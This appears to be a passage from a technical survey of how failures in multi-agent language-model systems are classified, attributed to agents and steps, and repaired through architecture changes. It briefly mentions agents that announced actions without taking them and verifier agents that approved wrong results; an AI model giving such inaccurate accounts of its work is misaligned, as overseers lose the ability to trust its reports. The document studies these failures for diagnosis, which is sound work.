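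*Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied MAST to agents that investigate faults in computer systems. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and the gap was at least 40 percentage points with two other models. Cemri and colleagues had classed incorrect verification as an error that a run can contain and still succeed. Both findings can be right, because such an error can still lower the chance of success. But some of the gap comes from how incorrect verification is defined. Approving a wrong result counts as incorrect verification, but an equally careless check may not be counted if the result happens to be correct.

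### What a label proves about the cause

Annotators assign the labels from symptoms, although the category names suggest causes. For example, disobeying the task or the role counts as a system design issue, even though Cemri and colleagues list the model as a possible cause. Removing these two modes would reduce that category from 44.2% to 30.9%, slightly below inter-agent misalignment. Which category is largest therefore depends on where failures of unknown cause are placed.

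Reasoning-action mismatch, the most common failure mode under inter-agent misalignment, has a similar problem because an agent can commit it alone. An annotator could reasonably give the "inter-agent" label to the Pi CLI runs in which Kimi K2.7 announced actions but did not take them, although those runs involved only one agent and the fix was in the harness.

When a verifier misses an early error, Cemri and colleagues attribute the failure to the origin of the error and not only to the verifier. In the expenses system, a reader would label the planner's loss of the condition as disobeying the task or withholding information. A developer guided by that label would work on the planner, but sending the user's request to the reviewer could also have prevented the failure. The rule sensibly avoids blaming the last agent for everything, but it means that the 23.5% for verification probably understates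 how many failures better checking could stop.

Some labels tend to occur together. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between individual failure modes, and warn that an automatic annotator may confuse modes that have similar symptoms but different causes. Modes can also correlate because one failure leads to another. Agents that don't recognise when to stop will probably start repeating themselves, so a single faulty stopping rule can produce two labels and be counted twice in the shares of failures.

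The selection of modes is a more serious obstacle to any conclusion about design. Cemri and colleagues state in the NeurIPS version that they concentrate on patterns that better design could address. That is reasonable for improving designs, but if a table includes mainly such failures, most of them will look fixable by design, whatever the true proportion. MAST has no mode for a plain mistake in reasoning or an invented fact. Huang and colleagues, who had no such restriction, classed 15.3% of their local errors as hallucinations and 8.6% as reasoning errors.

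Readers have nonetheless drawn causal conclusions from the shares. *POIROT* (2026) cites MAST as showing that a large share of failures originates in design and coordination "rather than in the base model alone". Hayes, writing for the news site Forkast, goes much further and claims that 79% of multi-agent failures are not infrastructure, model or tool failures. That number matches the sum of the first two categories in the April version (41.77% + 36.94%), so the claim treats every case of disobedience and every reasoning-action mismatch as unrelated to the model, which MAST's developers don't claim.

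*Ask Your Advisor* uses MAST labels to describe the kinds of failure that remain after a weaker model has consulted a stronger one, and states that it doesn't treat the labels as causes. Even descriptive comparisons need care when architectures differ, because some failure modes can occur only in some systems. For example, a lone agent can't ignore another agent's input. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that step repetition, loss of history and conversation reset, as defined, require a shared process, so they don't arise in that form when each agent keeps its own records. A redesign can therefore bring a label's count to zero without making the system any more likely to finish the task.

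### Failures outside the taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues never claimed that MAST was complete, and in 2026 other researchers began to measure its gaps. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from GitHub and from published research. About 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of those in the literature were of types that MAST does not include. In a closer check of 50 cases, 39 did not fit any MAST category. These cases include ordinary agent software as well as teams of agents, so some fall outside what MAST was built to cover.

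*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) points to another gap in MAST. Its traces come from benchmarks, where a wrong answer or an unfinished task reveals the failure. In daily use, an agent can fail its operator for weeks without anyone noticing, and no benchmark trace would contain such a failure.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), by MAST's lead authors, argues that any list fixed in advance can't name failures that depend on roles or subjects it wasn't designed for. An example is a programming agent that always takes the best-looking next step on a problem that requires planning ahead. The paper's system, AdaMAST, uses language models to read a particular system's traces and write a new taxonomy for it. Across six subject areas, the taxonomies had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.14, meaning that two lists shared about one in seven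 of all the codes that appeared in either.

AdaMAST accepts a taxonomy once four language-model annotators apply it with an average agreement of at least κ = 0.75. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues stress that this shows only that the codes can be used consistently, not that they are correct. The same caution applies to MAST's κ of 0.88, because three people could agree that an agent withheld information and all be wrong about why.

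Fixed failure labels can still be useful even if they don't identify causes. When the coding agent SWE-agent reviewed its own work on a software-repair benchmark, it solved 60% of the tasks using free-form criticism, 68% using MAST's list of labels, and 70% using a list made for SWE-agent. Having a list seems to have mattered more in this case than which list the agent used.

### Faults traced to software components

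Shah and colleagues object that MAST doesn't link failures to the parts of a system. Their March 2026 study starts from repaired software instead of traces. They used keyword searches and GPT-4.1 to remove reports and code changes that weren't about bugs, then drew 385 faults from the 13,602 that remained. Of those faults, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications.

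Two researchers read the faults in batches of 25 and coded each one for what was defective, what the developers saw, and its root cause. The coding produced 34 types of fault, 12 classes of symptom and 12 classes of root cause. The fault types fall into four dimensions based on a system's architecture, including the agent's control loop, its connections to tools and the environment, and the software it runs on.

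Separating symptoms from root causes let the researchers search for recurring combinations. They used Apriori, an algorithm shops also use to find products that customers buy together. It measures a rule's support, the share of all faults that show the whole combination, and its confidence, the share of cases with the first feature that also have the second. If 20 of the 385 faults involved an endless loop, and 16 of those 20 came from a wrong stopping condition, the rule "loop → wrong stopping condition" would have a support of 4.2% and a confidence of 80%. (These counts are invented, but Shah and colleagues mention a rule of this kind.) They caution that such rules don't establish causality.

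The loop rule is helpful because MAST's most common label, step repetition, also describes endless repetition. An annotator who reads only the trace sees the repeated steps but not their cause, which may be a condition in the code that can never be true. With the rule, a programmer knows where to look first and can test whether the condition is the cause by correcting it and rerunning the task.

Shah and colleagues' root causes are better supported than MAST's categories, because each comes from a problem that developers closed, often with a code change that people could inspect. An accepted repair is a rough version of the architecture test on a single fault, although nobody reran the systems hundreds of times. Because the sample is drawn from problems that developers closed, it leans even more heavily towards architectural causes than MAST does.

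The researchers also asked 145 developers whether the fault types matched their experience. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 83.8% said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. Respondents found that it omitted, among other things, failures of meaning, in which the software runs normally but the content is wrong, and problems of coordination between agents. These failures leave the fewest traces in a project's code, and finding them still requires someone to read the messages.

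## Tracing a failure to one agent and one step

An expert needs about half an hour to read a failed run and decide which agent went wrong and at which message. Since 2025, researchers have tried to automate this work, called failure attribution, with language models. Attribution locates the misstep in the trace, which a MAST label doesn't do because it gives only the kind of misstep. It is a form of root-cause analysis, the search for the event that started a failure. That event may come long before the failure is visible.

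Each step in a trace belongs to one agent, so a method that finds the right step also finds the right agent. A method can, however, find the right agent and still pick the wrong step. In a run with four agents and 60 steps, a random guess is right about a quarter of the time for the agent and one time in 60 for the step.

### What makes an error decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave the definition that most later work uses in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They write a run as τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), where sₜ is the state of the system at step t and aₜ is the action of the one agent whose turn it is. Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds.

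Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Replace aₜ with a correct action, keep every earlier step, and let the later steps change in response. If τ′ is the new run, the mistake is a decisive error when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

A run can contain several decisive errors, so the definition selects the earliest:

(i*, t*) = the decisive pair (i, t) with the smallest t.

In message 2 of the expenses run, the planner drops the condition about refunds. If the plan included that condition, the coder would presumably follow it, as it followed the original plan, and the totals would be right. No agent acts before the planner, so the decisive error is (planner, 2).

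Message 3 is harder to judge. Replacing the coder's program with a correct one, which leaves out the refunds, would save the run. But the coder never saw the condition, and whoever writes the replacement has read the user's request and so adds information the coder didn't have. The original program was a mistake when compared with the request, but not when compared with the plan.

The definition also doesn't specify what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that every later action is correct, the first mistake in a failed run is always decisive, because fixing it leaves no mistakes. If the agents continue on their own after the correction, they may fail for some other reason, and the result can differ from one rerun to the next. A correction might raise the chance of success from 5%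 to 60%, and the definition has no threshold for calling that decisive.

Some runs have no decisive error under the second reading. If the planner drops the refunds and the coder separately misreads the dates, fixing either mistake alone still leaves the total wrong. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most.

### Who&When and the first three methods

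Who&When, the dataset that came with the definition, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, though the designs are less varied than the number of systems suggests. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single task, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other system is Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web-browsing agent. It contributed 58 runs, which range from 5 to 130 steps. All the tasks are questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two tests that require web searches and other tools.

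Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those until they agreed. They read the logs and checked the websites that the agents had visited, but they did not correct steps and rerun the systems, so the labels are informed opinions about what a correction would have done.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to act as the judge, in three ways:

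- Whole log: the judge reads everything at once and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Halving: the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task in the judge's prompt.

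| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The paper's main results, 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% in identifying the step, come from different methods. A judge that reads the whole log can compare all the agents, but it does worse than chance at identifying the step where the error occurred.

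Reading step by step has a different weakness in that one false alarm ends the search. If the judge wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps (an invented rate), it has a 63% chance of reaching an error at step 10, but only a 23% chance of reaching one at step 30. Repeatedly halving the log takes few decisions, about seven for 128 steps, but every one has to be right. At 80% accuracy per decision, the judge would find the step only 21% of the time. Programmers use halving to find the change that broke a program because they can test the version in the middle, but there is usually nothing to test in half a conversation between agents.

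In the longest logs, those with more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never identified the right step. Two of the methods can be combined by having the judge first name an agent from the whole log and then read only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on Magentic-One to 12.3%, from 7.9% for reading step by step alone. The combination used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

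These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both the judges and the methods have improved a good deal.

### Following an error through the log

A wrong fact in step 4 may cause a failure in step 19, with a dozen unrelated messages in between. Several later methods therefore turn the log into a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it depends on.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, which uses a language model to split the run into subtasks and record what each agent observed, thought and did, and what result it got back. The model also writes a standard for each subtask, covering its goal, the information it needs and the criteria for accepting its result. CHIEF then works backwards from the last subtask to find those that don't meet their standard, and identifies the suspicious agents and steps within them.

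A last round of screening separates the step where an error started from the steps that only show its effects. If a step received good inputs and produced a bad output, the error started there. If its inputs were already bad, CHIEF traces the data back to the step that first corrupted them. When agents get stuck in a loop, CHIEF assigns the failure to the planner if it keeps giving the same order despite the errors, and to the executor if the planner keeps trying new approaches that the executor fails to carry out. CHIEF ignores errors that the agents later corrected.

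On Who&When, CHIEF finds the right agent in 76.8% of the generated teams' runs and the right step in 52.0%. On Magentic-One's longer runs, the figures are 77.6% and 29.3%. CHIEF draws on worked solutions to tasks from GAIA and AssistantBench, which also supplied Who&When's tasks, so it may do less well on tasks without worked solutions.

DCFA also builds a graph. It lists every small deviation in the run, then links two steps only if a language model judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It picks a likely decisive error from the graph and checks the steps around it. For each candidate, it joins a corrected version of the run up to that step to the original steps after it, and a language model estimates the outcome.

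That estimate is weaker evidence than a rerun. The original later steps responded to the uncorrected errors, so the system would probably never have produced the joined run. DCFA's developers acknowledge this by calling their method "counterfactual-inspired". They report step accuracy on Who&When up to 8.27% above earlier methods, across six judge models.

### Filtering the log, or doing without a judge

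Long logs make judges less accurate, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, remove most of the log before the judge sees it. Their filter, DuoTrace, is a small neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct the steps of successful runs. It reconstructs unusual steps poorly, and these steps get higher scores. DuoTrace gives the judge the 20% of steps with the highest scores, each with the step that called it and the steps it called.

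On Who&When, the filter raised the accuracy of all six judging methods tested, by an average of 11.2 percentage points for the agent and 7.7 for the step. The best combination paired the filter with CORRECT, a method that reuses patterns from earlier failures, and found the right agent in 72.3% of all runs and the right step in 50.0%. The filter also raised accuracy on two other collections of failed runs, AgentErrorBench and part of LongRCA.

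The filter seems to find the error more reliably than the judges. In the generated teams' runs, it ranked the labelled step in the top 20% of steps in 98.4% of cases. These runs have at most ten steps, so the top 20% is at most two steps. Picking one of the two at random would be right about half the time, and five of the six judges did slightly or considerably worse. The judges' input also included the neighbouring steps, which may have reduced their accuracy.

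Li, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning*, replace the judge with a graph neural network called AFANet. It represents each message as a node and links consecutive messages and messages by the same agent, so that linked nodes influence one another's scores. Much of its input is simple, such as how much a message's vocabulary differs from that of the previous message or from the same agent's usual wording. AFANet returns an agent and a type of error, but not a step.

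AFANet has only 65,000 parameters and processes in about a second what takes a 7-billion-parameter language model over three minutes. On AEGIS-Bench, whose failures come from deliberately inserted errors, it had an F1 score of 74.2 for naming the faulty agent. F1 combines the share of named agents that are faulty with the share of faulty agents that the method names. On Who&When, where it had no training, it scored 37.9, below all six commercial models in the comparison.

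Removing every link from the graph lowered the agent score on AEGIS-Bench only to 71.3, so the graph contributed little there. AFANet may therefore have learned mostly to recognize inserted errors, which would explain why it transfers poorly to errors that agents make on their own.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

A developer who has the system can test by experiment whether a step was the decisive error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a dataset built for such tests. It holds 220 failed runs from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and the programming agent SWE-agent, each with a working copy of the system. In the paper's replay method, a judge picks candidate steps from the trace, restarts the system at those points, and checks how the run changes.

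The judge found the right step in 30.3% of runs from the trace alone and in 33.3% with replay. The gain is six runs out of 220, which could be chance. The share of runs in which it identified the right agent barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.7%.

More complete records made a larger difference. Who&When mostly records what the agents wrote, while TraceElephant also records the exact input to every model call, the agents' prompts, and a description of the system. When Chen and colleagues removed these inputs and descriptions, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. They also estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When's runs, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. Some of the judges' mistakes on Who&When may therefore be due to missing evidence.

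Early errors remain hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the judge located 52% of the errors that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad division of the task early in a run may cause no visible trouble for many steps.

FAMAS instead repeats the failed task many times and looks for actions that are associated with failure. It doesn't test a correction, so an action that results from the error can also score highly. In the DuoTrace paper's comparison on Who&When, FAMAS found the right step in 41.4% of Magentic-One's runs, more than any other method there, but in only 23.8% of the generated teams' runs.

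### Errors that a model registers but doesn't report

A judge may have better information about an error than its answer suggests. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, looked for this information in the model's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. They took the activations x at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum,

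s(x) = w·x + b,

to give a high score to the step that the experts had labelled. On new runs, the probe's answer is the step with the highest score.

The probes were much more accurate than the models' own answers. On the generated teams' runs in Who&When, seven small open models named the right step in at most 24% of cases with any of the prompts tried, while probes of the same models found it in 37% to 48%. On Magentic-One's runs, the models' best prompted accuracy ranged from 4% to 18%, and the probes' accuracy ranged from 18% to 29%.

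Zheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between a model's knowledge and its output. But a probe is trained on labelled runs and can exploit regularities in them. Chen and colleagues found that Magentic-One's decisive errors cluster in the early steps, so a probe that had learned little more than a step's position might also beat an unaided answer. Testing a probe that received only the position would have shown how much of the advantage could come from position alone.

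A further experiment gives the researchers' interpretation some support. They found attention heads (parts of the model that determine which earlier text it draws on) that focused on the faulty step, and others that shaped the final answer. They then fed the step that the first group focused on into the second group. On the generated teams' runs, this raised every model's step accuracy above its best prompted result, to between 22% and 38%. The models could therefore use at least some of the information.

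All seven models are small, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The same paper prompted five large commercial models directly, and several identified the right step more often than any probe. It is unknown whether the large models' activations also contain signs of errors that are missing from their output, because probing requires access to those activations.

The next table sets out the recent results on Who&When, with agent accuracy before the slash and step accuracy after it.

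| Method | Generated teams (short runs) | Magentic-One (longer runs) |
|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 76.8% / 52.0% | 77.6% / 29.3% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.2% / 58.7% | 72.4% / 31.0% |
| FAMAS | 55.6% / 23.8% | 62.1% / 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 66.7% / 50.8% | 82.1% / 35.7% |

The methods used different judge models, and the percentages for Opus 5 are consistent with tests on only 63 short runs and 28 longer ones, so small differences between rows mean little. The labels have been public since 2025, and newer models may have been trained on some of them. Even so, a simple prompt to a 2026 model does about as well as elaborate methods. The best methods find the labelled step in somewhat more than half of short runs but miss it in most of the longer ones.

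### When any of three corrections would have worked

Suppose the developers of the expenses system send the user's request to every agent. The planner still leaves refunds out of the plan in message 2. The coder has the request but follows the plan in message 3. The reviewer also has the request, but tests the program on a file without refunds and approves it in message 4. Correcting any one of these three messages would have prevented the failure.

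Under the Who&When definition, the planner is responsible for the failure because its mistake came first. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and a mistake doesn't count if a later agent is supposed to catch it. By that rule the reviewer is responsible, since the run could still have succeeded until message 4. Neither rule selects the coder, although correcting the coder would have prevented the failure just as well.

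| Rule | Reviewer sees only the plan | Every agent sees the request |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Planner | Planner |
| Point where failure becomes inevitable | Planner | Reviewer |

In the original design, no agent after the planner could get information about the refunds, so both rules select the planner. With the new message route, TraceElephant's rule selects the reviewer, even though the planner makes the same mistake. The change in architecture moves responsibility from one agent to another, but no cell in the table contains the message route.

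Both rules describe the trace correctly, so studying it more closely won't show a developer which one is right. The earliest error is useful for preventing mistakes, and the missed check for catching them before they reach the user. An accuracy score on either dataset measures agreement with that dataset's rule as well as skill in finding causes.

### Experts who disagree about the cause

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that researchers should stop looking for a single cause. For their dataset, MP-Bench, three experts separately read 289 runs by Captain-Agent and Magentic-One teams. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and for each one they explained their choice and described what the agent should have done instead.

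Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%. In and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web before writing code and count the reverse order as a failure, while another might accept either order.

Some of the disagreement may arise simply because an expert who is stricter or reads more carefully than the others will make many marks that nobody else makes. The experts on TraceElephant, who had to choose one step under a shared rule, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 before any discussion (like κ, alpha measures agreement beyond chance). A shared rule probably makes experts agree more, but their agreement then depends partly on the rule.

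MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, and scores a judge on how closely its ranking matches. The score, nDCG@5, covers the judge's top five steps and runs from 0 to 1. On Magentic-One's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, against 0.13 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that results on Who&When were poor because it accepts only one answer, not because the models were weak. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because a ranked list can earn partial credit, unlike a single wrong answer. A ranked list is probably more useful to a developer, though, since it shows several places where a repair might work.

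### Faults that no agent committed

Every method that returns a pair (i, t), or a longer list of steps, has to choose from the agents that took part and the actions they took. However accurate these methods become, they can't return "the topology", which is not an agent, or "no check existed", which has no step number because a check that never happened leaves no entry in the log.

When the real defect is in the design, methods that trace a failure to one agent and one step name the nearest agent instead. In an example from the CHIEF paper, the user wanted a place within a five-minute walk, and the answer broke that condition. The fault may lie with the orchestrator, for leaving the condition out at step 14, or with the web-browsing agent, for neglecting it at step 16. A developer might instead fix the design rather than either step, by having the system copy the user's conditions into every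 instruction so that neither agent has to keep track of them.

A filter such as DuoTrace will also treat faults of this kind as normal, because its network learns from successful runs and the faults occur in those too. If the expenses reviewer never receives the request, for example, it is missing from successful and failed runs alike.

Attribution to an agent and a step can partly capture some architecture causes. Captain-Agent chooses its team during the run, and TraceElephant records that choice as a step, so an attribution method can identify a badly chosen team. TraceElephant also counts planning and tool-use modules as components that can be responsible for a failure. But a method can only blame a component that exists and acted during the run. Written explanations can also describe something that was missing. For example, an expert annotating MP-Bench could write that the reviewer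 lacked the request. But the expert then has to state on the form what the agent should ideally have done, which turns a design gap into advice for an agent.

Counting attributions over many runs can also help. In 2025, all three original methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures in Magentic-One, although they were often wrong about single runs. A developer can use such a count to decide which agent to examine, but can't tell from it whether the agent needs a better model or is receiving vague instructions from the orchestrator.

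Judges already use the description of the system to locate failures. When Chen and colleagues removed only the general information about each run, which includes the architecture and the agents' prompts, step accuracy on TraceElephant fell from 30% to 23%. A judge with this information could also be asked to identify design faults, but researchers would first need runs with labelled design faults to check its answers.

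### Replaying a run under a different design

Developers can use TraceElephant's working copies to test what would have happened if an agent had received different input, as well as if it had written something different. Adding a message route is one way to change an agent's input. Chen and colleagues' own method replays only single steps, but they suggest using the copies to examine the system's code for design faults and to change several things at once. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with damaged messages already came close to replaying the architecture, because it added a message route to runs that had failed.

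A developer could extend the definition of a decisive error along these lines. Let e be a change to the design, and let k be the first step that it affects. Keep steps 1 to k − 1 as they were, run the rest n times with the change and n times without it, and compare the results:

effect of e = (successes with e)/n − (successes without e)/n.

In the original expenses run, message 4 is the first point at which sending the request to the reviewer matters. The developer would keep the plan and the program and restart from that message. If 70 of 100 replays succeeded with the request and 4 of 100 without it (invented numbers), the request would raise the success rate by 66 percentage points. The developer needs the replays without the request because some failed runs succeed on a second attempt even when nothing is changed.

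The same calculation works for a corrected step, so a developer could compare correcting the planner's message with a design change, such as sending the reviewer the request. The comparison would favour the corrected message, because the person writing it already knows what went wrong, while a design change has to work on new tasks without that knowledge.

Replaying only failed runs doesn't show whether a design change breaks runs that used to succeed. For example, a reviewer agent that is now given the user's request may start rejecting correct programs, and a developer would discover this only by replaying successful runs too. Some steps can't be repeated faithfully, for example because a website has changed or a payment has gone through.

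Replay is limited mainly by how much of the old run can be reused after a design change. Adding a test before delivery leaves almost all of it unchanged. But a new prompt for the planner affects the first action, and splitting the coder's job between two agents produces messages with no counterpart in the old trace. In both of these cases, nothing useful is left to replay, so the developer has to run the new design from the beginning on many tasks, with the same model.

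## Changing the architecture while keeping the model

Cemri and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on ChatDev and AG2. For each system they made one version with new prompts and another with reorganised agents, then compared both with the original on the same tasks and model.

### Repairs to ChatDev and AG2

ChatDev's new prompts let only senior roles end a discussion and gave the reviewers better instructions. ChatDev normally goes through its phases without returning to earlier ones. The reorganised version kept the same team but looped back until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds. Cemri and colleagues tested the original and both modified versions on 32 requests for programs such as games and calculators, and on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

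| ChatDev version | 32 program requests | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% (8 solved) | 89.6% |
| New prompts | 34.4% (11 solved) | 90.3% |
| Looped review | 40.6% (13 solved) | 91.5% |

The looped version solved about three more of HumanEval's 164 problems than the original, which had failed only 17. It also solved five more of the 32 program requests. Even if it solved all eight requests that the original did, plus five others, a sign test would give p = 0.06, meaning two equally good versions would differ this consistently about 6% of the time. The researchers also give only one score for each version, so the unchanged ChatDev might have solved a few more tasks on a second try.

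The paper explains the 15.6-point gain in two ways. The main text credits a new step that checks the program against the task's overall objective, while the appendix describes the looped workflow. The chief technology officer agent's confirmation may be that check. But a developer could add either the check or the loop without the other, and this experiment can't show which one ChatDev needed.

Cemri and colleagues ran each version of AG2 six times on 200 altered grade-school maths problems from the GSM-Plus collection. The new prompt had a clearer structure and a section on verifying the answer. In the new architecture, three agents replaced the student and assistant: a solver that reasons without tools, a coder that writes and runs Python, and a verifier, the only agent that can end the conversation.

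| AG2 version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| New prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New team | 85.50% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4o, the new team's gain had a p-value of 0.03. That is the lowest value a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test can give for six pairs of runs, so the new team presumably scored higher in all six. With GPT-4, the gain was only 0.75 points (p = 0.4), which could easily be chance. The gain was about 3.8 points larger with GPT-4o than with GPT-4, so a developer who has tested a repair on one model can't assume it will work on another.

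The new prompt helped with both models. Unlike the original, it tells the agents to answer "None" when a problem lacks necessary data. Some of AG2's problems do lack such data, so part of the gain may simply come from agents knowing how to write an answer they had already worked out.

Cemri and colleagues also counted MAST labels before and after the repairs, and concluded that in both systems reorganising the agents works better than changing the prompts. But AG2's success rate was higher with the changed prompts than with the reorganised agents, clearly so with GPT-4 and by a negligible 0.17 points with GPT-4o. Removing more labelled missteps evidently doesn't always produce more correct answers.

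In the MAST paper's case studies, new prompts and changes to the architecture both reduced the number of failure labels across failure modes. These results don't support Meiklejohn (2026), *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, which reads the paper as showing that new prompts can repair design failures but not failures between agents.

### What a successful repair proves

If repairing the design reliably raises the success rate, the repair was enough to prevent some failures. The model may still have been at fault. In the invented table of reviewers and tests, for example, a stronger model helped as much as the tests did.

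Even the looped version of ChatDev left 19 of the 32 tasks unsolved. A further redesign might solve them, or GPT-4o might be unable to solve them in any design. Cemri and colleagues accept that high reliability may require changes to the models as well as the architecture.

### MetaGPT and ChatDev on the same model

Another way to hold the model fixed is to run two existing systems on it. Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT and ChatDev with GPT-4o on the same 100 programming tasks and labeled failures in the traces with their automatic annotator. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer labels than ChatDev for system design issues and inter-agent misalignment, but 1.56 times as many for task verification.

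They suggest that MetaGPT's written procedures keep its agents to their specifications, while ChatDev's separate review and testing phases catch more errors. Both suggestions are plausible, but the systems differ in their roles, prompts, message formats and checks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Adding ChatDev's testing phases to MetaGPT would test the second suggestion directly. Some of the difference may also come from how failures are labeled, because a system with fewer checks will receive more labels for missing verification.

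The difference in verification between the two designs also changes with the model. In the same paper's counts for open models, MetaGPT has 130 verification labels and ChatDev has 29 with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but with the weaker CodeLlama-7B, MetaGPT has 137 and ChatDev has 161.

### Five ways to organise the same forecasters

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, changed fewer things at once. They treat coordination as a separate layer that specifies who can message whom, who decides, when agents act, how the system combines their outputs, when it stops, and what it does if an agent fails. They varied this layer and kept the model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools, basic prompt and response length limit the same.

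They also gave every design access to the same information, following an argument by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi. If one design can retrieve more documents than another, its better results may come from the documents rather than from how the agents work together.

The agents had to estimate the probability of "yes" for 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All the questions were settled after the model's training data ended, and the agents couldn't search the web. The researchers compared five designs:

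- Pipeline: a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in sequence.
- Independent agents: three agents answer separately, and the system averages their estimates.
- Orchestrator: a planner divides the question among three specialists and combines their answers.
- Debate: three agents read one another's answers and revise their own, for up to two rounds.
- Consensus: three agents continue until their estimates are within 0.05 of one another, for up to three rounds.

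The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it was 0.249 for every design. Calibration error is high if, for example, events the agents give an 80% chance happen only half the time. Resolution is high if the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. Two designs with the same Brier score can therefore fail in different ways.

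| Design | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 55,253 |
| Independent agents | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 15,362 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 49,215 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 36,015 |
| Consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 15,113 |

Before the experiment, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted a "signature" for each design, meaning its pattern of calibration error and resolution. They count three of the five predictions as upheld, which is generous. The independent agents showed moderate calibration error and high resolution, as predicted. The orchestrator was predicted to have low calibration error but had the second highest.

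They expected consensus to have very low resolution and very low calibration error. Its resolution was the lowest, as expected, but its calibration error was the highest. However, their prediction was about error relative to the value on which the agents converged, which this score doesn't measure. For debate, they predicted how both quantities would change from round to round, which can't be checked from final scores. For the pipeline, they predicted only that everything would depend on the first stage, a prediction that fits almost any result.

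Three questions show how the designs can go wrong. On a question about the April oil price, where the correct answer was "yes", the betting market gave "yes" a 59% chance and the independent agents gave it 58%, but debate fell to 12% and consensus to 15%. On whether an actress would be nominated for an award, which she was, consensus gave 35% while the other designs gave 83% to 87%. On an American football bet, four designs gave 50% because they lacked evidence, but the pipeline gave 25% and was wrong. The researchers think its later stages built on an analysis with no real evidence behind it.

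These were the three questions on which the designs disagreed most, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The oil and award questions alone account for more than 40% of the gap between consensus and the independent agents. No difference between two designs was significant at the 0.05 level; the lowest p-value was 0.075. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that they would need about 500 questions to confirm that consensus is worse than the others, and up to about 2,500 for most of the remaining comparisons.

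None of the designs beat the market price, which scored 0.152 and was something the agents could look up. The experiment therefore mostly measures how well each design preserves a good estimate that its agents already have. The ranking could be quite different on tasks where agents have to find information or build something.

### Extra computation as a rival explanation

A redesigned system often makes more model calls than the original, and the extra calls could explain its gain. ChatDev's looped review, for example, gives the agents more chances to fix a program. If each run of the original ChatDev had an independent 25% chance of solving each task, two runs would solve 44% of the tasks at least once, slightly more than the looped version's 40.6%. The true figure would be lower because real tasks differ in difficulty, and the system would also need a way to pick out the successful program.

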